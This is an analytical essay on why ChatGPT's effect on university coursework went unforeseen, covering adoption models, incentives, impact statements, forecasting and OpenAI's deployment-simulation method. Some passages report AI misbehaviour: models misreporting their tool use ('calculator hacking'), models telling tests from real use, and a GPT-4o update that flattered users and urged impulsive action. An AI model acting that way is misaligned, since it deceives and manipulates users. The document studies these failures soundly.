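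The argument about uses is more relevant to ChatGPT. Because people can type anything into a language model, it may have abilities that its developer doesn't know about until someone tries the right prompt. To demonstrate this, Ganguli and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's language models could predict if a defendant would commit another crime, a use they thought nobody should adopt. They gave the models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and compared the predictions with those of COMPAS, a program built for the purpose. The largest model was right 63% of the time and COMPAS 66%, although nobody had designed the model for this task.

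The model was also biased in a similar way. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white defendants when the description mentioned race, and 1.5 times as often when it did not. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, though COMPAS made more of these errors overall. In a second, more benign experiment, the researchers found that as models got larger, they could increasingly work as simple recommendation systems with very little training data for the task.

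The argument explains why no developer can list every use of a model, but it only partly fits student essays. OpenAI's researchers had already named fraudulent essays as a misuse in 2020, and several of them, including Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had since moved to Anthropic and co-wrote this paper. The experiment on defendants also shows how a developer can investigate a worrying use before anyone adopts it, by trying the model in a sensitive setting, and OpenAI could have done the same with coursework.

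### How the use spread

Even a thorough test of ChatGPT's essays would have left out what students learned from one another. Mollenkamp (2022) interviewed a second-year student in Pittsburgh, referred to as Alex, for *Can Anti-Plagiarism Tools Detect When AI Chatbots Write Student Essays?* Alex found ChatGPT through Twitter about a week after its release, when his classmates were rushing to finish end-of-term papers. Most people seemed to be asking it for jokes and stories, but he gave it his essay questions.

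The first results were awkward and included inaccurate quotations. Alex varied his prompts and edited the text until his papers passed plagiarism checkers, then taught his friends how to do it. He also sold about five papers for "a couple of hundred bucks". This is a single anonymous account, but it describes how a use can spread within days without any change to the model.

A student's decision to use AI may also depend on how many others already do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies decisions of this kind, using a riot as its main example. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will. Suppose a crowd of 100 has one person with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

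If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first rioter would still break a window, but no one would join, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the original crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

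The rule behind both outcomes is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when a step brings in nobody new. In the second crowd this happens at 1%, because only one person in 100 has a threshold of 1% or lower.

For students, the threshold could be the number of classmates who must use ChatGPT for coursework before a particular student does so too. There are several reasons why others' choices might matter:

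- Some Middlebury students told Contractor and Reyes that bans were unfair because people who obeyed them fell behind those who used AI secretly.
- *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), a study based on interviews with 17 computing students in North America, found that some felt ashamed to use AI in front of their peers. That shame would probably fade as more of them used it.
- *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (2026), a review of research, concludes that students find AI use easier to justify when they believe everyone is doing it.

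Suppose the two crowds are two university courses. ChatGPT writes equally good essays for both, so a test of the model would give the same result for each. Yet every student in one course ends up using it, while only one student in the other does. The outcomes differ because one student's threshold differs, and even a survey of the students' average willingness would miss that.

Small changes to the product can matter too. If a simpler interface lowers every threshold above 0 by one, the two students who were waiting for two classmates to use ChatGPT now need only one. They join the first user, and soon all 100 are using it, even though the essays are no better than before.

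Real students don't follow their thresholds this exactly, which makes the outcome easier to predict. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people in the model occasionally join before reaching their threshold or hold back after reaching it. A little of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability, because someone who joins on a whim can fill the gap that stopped the others. The effect was stronger in larger groups. Among millions of students, many will try a chatbot out of curiosity, so a gap like the one in the second course is unlikely to last. The threshold model is therefore better evidence that the speed of adoption was unpredictable than that its eventual extent was unpredictable.

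Some evidence suggests that students' choices are linked in this way. Middlebury students estimated on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, close to the 62% who reported using it at least occasionally. Groups that used AI more also thought its use was more common. Contractor and Reyes could not tell whether these beliefs led students to use AI or students based their estimates on the people around them.

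### Harm from many acceptable essays

A test for harmful outputs would not flag an ordinary essay, because the harm comes from many such essays together. Economists call harm that a choice imposes on other people an externality. Here each student adds very little to the harm, and students who never use ChatGPT bear part of it.

People may notice the harm more easily if they consider the practice of using AI to write essays instead of the text it produces. Contractor and Reyes asked 101 undergraduates and college instructors outside Middlebury how AI affects learning when students use it for each of ten tasks. Respondents did not have to read any essays to answer, and 82.2% said that using AI to write them reduces learning, the highest share for any of the tasks. The survey took place in 2026, when the problem was well known, so people might have answered differently in 2022.

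*All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* describes another harm that builds up in this way. Students increasingly took their questions to AI instead of to classmates, and some said they felt isolated and missed solving problems with friends. Those who did not use AI also lost people to study with. ChatGPT may have given each student a correct and helpful answer, and a test of those answers would then have counted them as successes. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but they suggest that harms of this kind are not limited to essays.

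### How universities happened to mark students

The same chatbot would have had a smaller effect before the pandemic moved exams into students' homes. Cheating had also increased before ChatGPT appeared. According to Mollenkamp, Virginia Commonwealth University recorded 1,077 cases of academic misconduct in 2020–21, more than three times as many as before. Derek Newton, who writes a newsletter about academic fraud, blamed the growth of online courses and websites that supply homework answers. OpenAI had no part in those changes, but they determined how much damage a free tool that writes essays could do.

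AI use also varies within a single university. At Middlebury, adoption ranged from 53.8% among students in literature, a field known for its essays, to 87.4% in the natural sciences. Rules also differ between courses because the college has no general AI policy. When Contractor and Reyes asked students about hypothetical policies, 52.5% said they would be likely to use AI if it were unrestricted, but only 13.3% if it were banned. Students may overstate how well they would obey a ban.

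*Mathematical Modelling of Ethical AI Use in Higher Education* (Ogbo, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a small change in marking can change how a whole class behaves. Students choose between using AI responsibly and using it opportunistically to save effort, and they do better if they behave like their peers. The lecturer can give a reward, r, to responsible students who explain thoughtfully how AI contributed to their work. With the values the researchers chose, the main payoffs are as follows:

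| A student who uses AI | Paired with a responsible student | Paired with an opportunistic student |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibly, with a thoughtful explanation | r | r − 1 |
| Opportunistically | 0 | 2 |

In a class split evenly between the two types, responsible students average r − 0.5 and opportunistic students average 1, so the averages are equal when r is 1.5. In simulations with 100 students who copied their more successful peers, nearly the whole class was opportunistic when r was below 1.5 and responsible when it was above 1.5.

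Ogbo and colleagues invented the values and did not test the model on real students, so the figure of 1.5 does not apply to actual courses. Still, the model illustrates a second reason why testing ChatGPT alone could not have revealed the outcome: lecturers can change how students use a chatbot by changing the marking scheme.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new and easy to control, too little is known about its harmful social effects to justify controlling it. By the time those effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

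His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution cars would cause. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but by then so much else depended on cars that changing them was difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that interest groups form around a technology and obstruct later attempts to control it.

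Some of ChatGPT's history fits this well. Before the launch, OpenAI could easily have changed or delayed the product, but its staff had no idea how many people would use it. A few months later the scale was clear, but OpenAI had millions of users to lose, and its survey suggested that a watermark would put some of them off. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also thought competition makes mistakes harder to correct, because it leaves fewer options open and makes those involved less critical.

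ChatGPT's case differs from the car's in three ways. First, people had identified the effect on essays before the release. Second, the effect became visible within weeks rather than decades. Third, ChatGPT stayed easy to change, because it ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could update it for everyone at once. Universities found it much harder to change assessment, which they had built up over generations. Collingridge's dilemma describes a technology that becomes entrenched, but here the university assessment that ChatGPT disrupted was already entrenched.

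Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, because he did not think better prediction could solve the problem. OpenAI later argued along similar lines for releasing first and correcting problems afterwards. ChatGPT's effect on assessment became clear quickly, but universities could not easily undo it.

The philosopher Croy (1996) objected in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that following this advice requires prediction. Making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how bad the mistakes might be. He also argued that technologies are rarely either completely unpredictable or too established to change. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars.

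ChatGPT in November 2022 was closer to Croy's electric car than to the car of 1908. GPT-3 had been out for two years, and Mike Sharples had already described how such models would affect assessment. It was still very uncertain how many people would use ChatGPT, but OpenAI knew enough to justify a small study or a warning.

### The case that nobody was paid to look

The rival explanation is that OpenAI could have foreseen the effect but missed it because finding it would not have benefited the company. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked in the industry and knew its pressures, described the incentives in the paper where they argued that models are unpredictable. Predictable improvements in overall performance make investing in a large model less risky. Releasing one also brings prestige, which helps a company recruit researchers and sell other services. They predicted that developers would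 have strong reasons to release models "despite high uncertainty" about what those models could do.

OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT fits the prediction. According to a *Forbes* passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI returned to its shelved chatbot in November 2022 as other AI products, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, set off a boom. Studying the chatbot's effect on coursework would have taken time while rivals moved ahead. If the study had found a problem, OpenAI would have had a reason to delay a product it wanted to release, and most of the benefit would have gone to lecturers and honest students.

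OpenAI paid Anna Mills to look at GPT-4, so the explanation that "nobody was paid to look" is not literally true. But the company had no comparable reason to act on what she found. The explanation therefore works better if it covers acting on warnings as well as looking for problems.

This explanation fits universities less well, because they had to deal with the disruption themselves and so had good reason to prepare. Education Week reported in August 2022 that some educators were already trying to tell American school districts that "this stuff is coming". Most universities still did little before December. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-detection software, had a commercial reason to prepare for machine-written essays. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, one of its vice presidents told Mollenkamp that the company was "very confident" it could detect them, but it would not have a tool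 ready until the following year.

A warning benefits every university, so each could wait for another to do the work, and none could test OpenAI's unreleased models. That may explain why universities did not run a large study, but not why so few read Sharples's article and reconsidered even one exam. Some may have doubted that many students would use the tools.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

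OpenAI's internal messages from 2022 would be the most direct evidence. If they showed that the ChatGPT team never thought of student essays, that would suggest a failure of imagination. If they showed that someone raised the issue and a manager dismissed it as a distraction from the launch, incentives would be the better explanation. No such messages are public, so the evidence has to come from what OpenAI did.

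OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to forecast ChatGPT's traffic correctly, since it had to pay for the computers and would lose users if the site crashed, but its staff still guessed far too low. Stronger incentives might have led OpenAI to study essays more carefully, but judging by this indirect evidence, they would probably not have produced a good estimate of how many students would use ChatGPT.

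If ignorance had been the only obstacle, OpenAI should have acted soon after January 2023, when it knew about the effect. It released guidance and a detector that month, but its watermark and usage figures took years longer, and poor foresight does not explain that delay.

| Part of the case | Better explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI greatly underestimated the number of users | Hard to foresee | An accurate forecast would have helped OpenAI itself |
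| OpenAI named fraudulent essays in 2020 but did not test ChatGPT's effect on coursework | Incentives | It knew of the misuse, and a small test would have been cheap |
| Most universities did not prepare | Hard to foresee, at least in scale | They would bear the cost themselves |
| OpenAI did not warn universities about GPT-4's essays | Incentives, including secrecy | It had the model and a specialist's advice |
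| OpenAI kept back its watermark after 2023 | Incentives | The effect on essays was already public |

The two explanations also overlap, because a developer can reduce its uncertainty by spending time and money on trials. OpenAI could have given a few universities a free chatbot for one term and counted how many students used it for coursework. The result would have been rough, since those students would not have had friends everywhere else using it too. The trial would also have taken months, and OpenAI was in a hurry to launch.

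## Which methods of anticipating social effects have been tried, and how well do they work?

OpenAI's researchers named machine-written essays as a harm in 2020, but naming a harm is much easier than estimating how many people it will affect and when. Academics and developers have tried impact statements, scenarios, machine-written lists of harms, hired forecasters and replays of old conversations. Only the replays have published figures comparing predictions with what happened, and replays predict how a model will reply, not how institutions will respond.

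### Impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring every paper to include a statement about its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 papers from that year. The average statement was 169 words long. Around 10% of papers opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". Counting words is a crude measure, but authors have a reason to emphasise benefits because they want reviewers to accept their papers.

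The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It mentioned fraudulent essays, but only in passing. All four peer reviewers praised the discussion of impacts in their published reviews, and one wrote that it could make "a great NeurIPS paper in itself", but none mentioned essays. One said they had no expertise in the ethics of machine learning. The reviewers were deciding whether the conference should accept the paper, so although a reviewer who worried about essays could have asked for another paragraph, the review process gave them no way to warn universities.

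NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors now had to say whether they had discussed potential negative effects, and the conference could reject a paper on ethical grounds, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022). *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog, reports that by 2023 the question began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". ICML, another large conference, later introduced its own impact statements. None of these rules applied to ChatGPT, because OpenAI launched it with a blog post instead of a conference paper.

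### Why computer scientists seldom look ahead

In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, all of whom built systems that the public used or might one day use. All 20 said it was important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none, although 18 had already had a project with unintended consequences.

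The interviewees gave several reasons. They knew of no standard method, and their careers depended on publishing quickly. Some relied on their university's ethics board, but under American rules these boards must protect study participants and may not consider effects on society at large. Others thought that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their work was too obscure for anyone to misuse. *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* (Pang, 2024) also reports that some professors rely on their students, who have taken more ethics courses, while students rely on their professors' experience.

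One interviewee told a story much like ChatGPT's, in which the developers underestimated how many people would use their system. The interviewee's research team had put a demonstration of a language system online, expecting few visitors because research prototypes rarely attract many. "[S]uddenly, a lot of people played with it," the researcher recalled, and the team spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter.

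The interviewees were academics, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about AI companies, though every interviewee had worked or collaborated with industry. Unlike most of them, OpenAI had written down the risk of essay fraud. Do and colleagues point out that people may anticipate a consequence they don't intend, and they quote two scholars who object that the term "unintended consequence" excuses "the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions". OpenAI did not intend to disrupt university assessment, but it may still have been able to anticipate the disruption.

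Interviewees asked for checklists, examples of good practice and a record of past mistakes. Pang recommends considering social effects when researchers choose a problem, because they become attached to a project and find it hard to change later. For ChatGPT, that would have meant starting in early 2022, when the team began building a chatbot. This would have left time to consult universities before the autumn term.

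### Scenarios and machine-written lists of harms

In scenario writing, people describe a possible future in enough detail to see what would follow from it. In design fiction, a related practice, they invent a world to think through the problems of a real technology. Designers also use decks of cards with prompts about who might be affected and how. Do and colleagues note that people often assume such methods work, and that the methods are hard to evaluate.

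A scenario for ChatGPT might have followed a lecturer with 200 essays to mark in January 2023. She suspects that students used ChatGPT for 30 of them but can't prove it, and she has to decide by Friday whether to accuse anyone. The writer would then have to work out how her department responds, such as by moving the exam into a hall or changing the coursework. A list entry such as "fraudulent academic essay writing" doesn't require anyone to think through those steps. But a vivid story can make an unlikely future seem likely, and it contains no estimate of how many lecturers will be in this position.

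Researchers have also used language models to write scenarios and lists. With a tool called AHA!, a user describes an AI system and its possible faults, and GPT-3 writes short stories about people those faults might harm. The tool would have worked poorly for anticipating ChatGPT's effect on university essays, since few users would enter the ability to write good essays as a fault.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) tested how good and varied such lists are. The researchers collected 91,930 news articles about AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023 by 266 outlets in 30 countries. Of these, 17,590 mentioned harms. A language model summarised each of those articles as a description of the technology and one or more harms, which gave 37,689 pairs. The researchers fine-tuned two models, GPT-3 and the smaller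 Mistral-7B, on most of the pairs. They then gave 514 held-out descriptions to these two models and to two others not fine-tuned on the pairs, including GPT-4, and asked each model for one harm per description.

The researchers rated all of GPT-4's 514 answers as harms, and 511 of them as very plausible. They rated none of the harms named by the four models as implausible. But the harms GPT-4 named were less varied than those in the news. The table shows five of the ten categories.

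| Category of harm | News articles | GPT-4 | GPT-3 trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as disinformation and bias | 42.0% | 26.7% | 36.0% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 13.0% |
| Economic, such as lost jobs | 9.9% | 24.5% | 8.9% |
| AI-generated content, including academic integrity | 1.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles and drones | 1.2% | 0% | 2.3% |

GPT-4 produced no harms in the category that included academic integrity, about a year after ChatGPT had made it a familiar problem. This may be partly because the researchers asked for only one harm at a time. A user who asked for fifty might well get some involving essays. The trained GPT-3 did produce a few harms in this category, but about 15% of its answers were not harms at all. Its training articles also ran until June 2023, so it could have learned of the essay problem from news about ChatGPT.

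The harms on these lists are plausible, but nobody checked whether they later happened, how many people they affected or when. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, but their training data includes years of articles about students and chatbots, so asking them to predict ChatGPT's effects would test their memory rather than their ability to predict. For a fair test, researchers would take a model whose training data ends before a product's release, have it rank the likely effects, and compare the ranking with what happened.

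*Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) argues that foresight is only one part of anticipation. In its framework, a team first plans who will take part, what to study and how it will respond. The team then looks for possible effects, acts on them, and reviews how well the process worked. The paper mentions Farsight, a tool from Google researchers that helps developers think of risks. Farsight's users also wanted suggestions for addressing those risks.

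Katzman and colleagues would not judge anticipation by whether the predictions came true, because a team that foresees a harm and prevents it makes its own prediction false. This is a fair point, but ignoring accuracy makes failure hard to detect, since a team could take credit for every harm that never happened. Conditional predictions reduce the problem. A team could write, "If we release this model without warning universities, then within a year at least a tenth of students will hand in text it generated", and anyone could check the prediction if the team went ahead without a warning.

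### Forecasters with a track record

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI hired forecasters to predict one social effect, a faster race between AI developers, which it feared would lower safety standards. It chose them for their results in forecasting competitions, which compare people's predictions with what happens, rather than for their academic or professional standing. OpenAI asked them how changing the release's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect specific signs of a race.

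The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would slow the race, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI reported these predictions in the system card but did not say that it changed the release because of them. It did say that it spent six months on safety work before the launch partly because it was worried about a race. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training ended, so if the forecasters meant six months beyond the planned date, it did not wait the extra six months.

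OpenAI also said it had learned from recent releases that a quiet launch may do little when a model offers new abilities that are easy to use. This description fits ChatGPT, although OpenAI did not name it.

OpenAI called its approach "still experimental", and outsiders can't tell how well it worked because the company did not publish the number of forecasters, the exact questions or any probabilities. Even with those details, the forecast about a delay would be hard to check, because nobody can observe the race that would have followed a release in September 2023.

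Forecasts about essays would have been much easier to check. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI could have asked the same people what share of British undergraduates would use a chatbot for assessed work within a year of its free release. The first HEPI survey later put the figure at 53%. An accurate forecast would have supplied the missing estimate of size. But OpenAI would first have had to think of the question, and forecasters who knew how many earlier chatbots had failed might have guessed too low, as OpenAI's staff did.

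Forecasters usually give probabilities, and this matters. Suppose a forecaster had thought that 100,000 users, the top guess in OpenAI's betting pool, was the most likely outcome but had also allowed for larger ones. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes, as before, that roughly a fifth of users are students, spread over about 20,000 universities.

| Users | Probability | Student users per university |
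|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70% | 1 |
| 3 million | 20% | 30 |
| 30 million | 10% | 300 |

The most likely outcome is one student per university, but the probability-weighted average is about 37 (0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 300). Most of that average comes from the 300-student outcome, which the forecaster gives only a 10% chance. A developer that asks only for a best guess would tell universities not to worry, but one that sees all three rows might warn them, since a warning takes little effort.

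### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which it uses to predict how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
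2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the prediction.
5. After the release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare.

The researchers studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the actual rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

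OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports prediction errors as ratios. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, predictions of 15 and of 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. That was the median error, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

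The method was most useful when behaviour changed. Among forbidden kinds of content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen for their difficulty, was right in 7 of them. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the method, because many rates hardly moved. OpenAI says it has already used results from these simulations in decisions about releases.

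Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulation had copied the product perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. This estimate is encouraging for routine updates, when mostly the same people use the new model for mostly the same things. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model lets people do.

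Simple arithmetic shows why ChatGPT was outside the method's reach. The overall rate of any behaviour is an average over different kinds of conversation:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each w is the share of conversations of one kind, and each r is how often the behaviour occurs in that kind. A replay with the new model gives new values of r but keeps the old values of w. If a kind of conversation does not occur in the old records, its w is zero, so it adds nothing to the prediction, however large its r.

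Suppose OpenAI had replayed its GPT-3 records with ChatGPT in November 2022 and found that 0.1% of the conversations were students asking for essays. It would have predicted the same rate after release. If the share then rose to 10% because students could now use a free web page, the prediction would have been too low by a factor of 100. If the number of conversations also grew a hundredfold, the number of essays would have grown 10,000-fold. These figures are invented, but the two increases would multiply whatever their size.

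OpenAI also had no reason to count essays as misbehaviour. The 2026 paper does mention schoolwork, but as a source of error. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it mistook about 5% of the real ones for tests, and many of these seemed to be people asking for help with school assignments.

Outsiders can use a version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Predictions based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent records. Education researchers could use such a collection to study what students ask for without waiting for a company to publish figures, although none like it existed before ChatGPT.

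### A pilot for late 2022

To learn how new users behave, a developer has to give some of them the product. The following design is an illustration, and nobody proposed it at the time. Unlike in OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, the first users would be the people whose behaviour the developer wanted to understand, and someone would measure that behaviour.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
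| Places | Six universities of different kinds, in two countries |
| Courses | 24 courses with a take-home essay, four at each university |
| Access | Two courses at each university, chosen at random, get the chatbot; the other two do not |
| Students | About 100 per course, so 1,200 with access |
| Duration | Eight weeks, from 3 October to 25 November 2022 |
| Results | By 16 December |

The developer would measure how many students hand in essays that the chatbot largely wrote. It keeps a record of everything its chatbot writes, so an independent researcher could compare those records with the essays, with names removed. The developer would also measure how many of these essays the markers notice without being told which courses have access, and how use changes from week to week, including in the courses without access, since students share passwords. Each university's head of assessment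 would estimate how long it would take to replace the essay with supervised work.

The universities would have to agree not to punish anyone based on the pilot, and students would have to consent to the comparison. An ethics board might reasonably object to giving students a tool for cheating. The developer could answer that it was about to release the same tool to everyone without ethics review.

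The number of courses matters more than the number of students, because students in the same course copy one another. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of students, m is the number per course, and ρ runs from 0, if classmates are no more alike than strangers, to 1, if they all behave identically. With 1,200 students, 100 per course and a ρ of 0.05, the pilot would be as informative as a random sample of about 200. If 10% of students handed in the chatbot's work, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. Doubling the students in each course would raise the effective sample only to about 220, while doubling the number of courses would raise it to about 400.

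The developer would publish its decision rule before the pilot began. For example, it might promise to warn universities if the share of students handing in the chatbot's work could be 5% or more, given the margin of error, and markers noticed fewer than half of those essays. It would then send university associations the results and sample essays in December, and wait three months before opening the chatbot to the public. Otherwise it would publish the results and release the chatbot in January. Because the rule uses the upper end of the margin of error, a measured share of about 3% would meet the first condition. The rule is deliberately cautious because an unnecessary warning does less damage than a missing one.

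The markers would very probably have missed most of the essays, as they later did at the University of Reading. It is less certain that the other condition would have been met. In HEPI's first survey, 3% of students said they had pasted in AI text unedited, and 13% said they had edited it first. The figures might have been lower over eight weeks, possibly below the threshold. If the rule had triggered a delay, ChatGPT would have come out in mid-March 2023, close to OpenAI's original schedule, but a rival might have released first.

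Even a well-run pilot would have missed a lot. It would have shown what students do once they have a chatbot, but not that tens of millions of people would want one, so the developer would still have needed to forecast the number of users. Students in the pilot would have known they were being studied, and could not have picked up tricks from strangers on Twitter. Eight weeks is too short to show whether students learn less. A pilot in universities would not have covered schools. The developer would also have run the pilot only because someone had already identified essays as a risk, and would not have run one for an effect nobody had thought of.

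## Have developers foreseen the effects of later releases better?

Developers have become better at testing how their models behave, but not clearly better at foreseeing their effects on institutions. Four more cases support this. Developers and others warned early about election disinformation, and its effect in 2024 was small. OpenAI estimated which jobs its models could affect, but not how many would disappear. It also released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, after some of its testers had sensed a problem. When it released a free tool for writing scientific papers, it didn't mention the people who have to review them.

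### Disinformation in elections

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly for fear of machine-written fake news, but did not estimate how many voters would see such news or believe it. Others made bolder forecasts before the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, quote a warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cite a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. They conclude that the predicted effects did not happen, and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more.

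*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, covers all 78 uses of AI that *Wired* magazine had collected from the 2024 elections worldwide. In 39 of them, nobody had meant to deceive voters. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to people. For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making a similar fake without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a photo editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count from the American election in which fakes made without AI were seven times as common as those made with it.

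OpenAI was right that propagandists would use its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes accounts that wrote about the American presidential campaign, apparently without reaching a meaningful audience. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), another group used ChatGPT to fake comments on its own posts before Ghana's presidential election. An operation that probably came from China had more success. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published long anti-American articles that it had written in Spanish with ChatGPT, in at least one case as sponsored content.

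Before the 2024 elections, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI would not cause a flood of effective propaganda, because it lowers the cost of producing false stories but not of spreading them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign spends $500 on a fake video and $50,000 on getting people to watch it. If AI makes the video for free, the campaign saves about 1% of its spending. A student who pays a ghostwriter $500 has no distribution costs, because the lecturer has to read whatever the student hands in, so a free chatbot saves the student the full $500.

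Voters are also hard to persuade. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

The evidence has gaps, though. *Wired* may have missed many cases, the most successful propaganda may be the hardest to detect, and OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models. The studies also concern the models of 2024 and mostly cover fake posts, pictures and recordings, so they can't show what happens when voters have long conversations with stronger chatbots. The forecast was a false alarm about 2024, but it could still prove right about a later election.

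### Jobs

OpenAI's researchers made a more careful forecast about work. In March 2023, days after GPT-4's release, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published *GPTs are GPTs*, an estimate of how far language models could affect American jobs. They called a task "exposed" if a model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Their main measure gave half weight to tasks that a model could speed up only with extra software built around it. In simplified form,

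exposure of a job = (D + 0.5S) / N

where D is the number of tasks that the model alone speeds up, S is the number that also need the software, and N is the number of tasks in the job. A job with 20 tasks, of which 4 are exposed directly and 6 need software, has an exposure of 35%. By this measure, about 80% of American workers had jobs with an exposure of at least 10%, and about 19% had jobs with an exposure of at least half.

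The researchers did not predict when employers would adopt the models or whether they would cut jobs, and no one can predict either from exposure alone. If half of a worker's tasks take half as long, the whole job takes 75% of the time. A firm could then manage with a quarter fewer staff if its orders held steady, but it would still need everyone if orders grew by a third.

The outcome so far depends on the workers studied. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen combined the exposure estimates with American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022, but there was no such decline among older workers in the same occupations. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in exposed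 occupations and linked their answers to official records. They ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on pay or hours. In March 2026, economists at Anthropic reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, but they found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those jobs.

These findings can all be true if employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners before they dismiss anyone. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could also have hurt young applicants, and researchers have not fully separated their effects from those of AI. OpenAI did more to anticipate the effects on jobs than it had done for essays, since it estimated how much work was exposed to AI and published its method. But it did not predict how employment would change. Its forecast of exposure is compatible with large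 job losses and with none, so the employment evidence can neither confirm nor refute it.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

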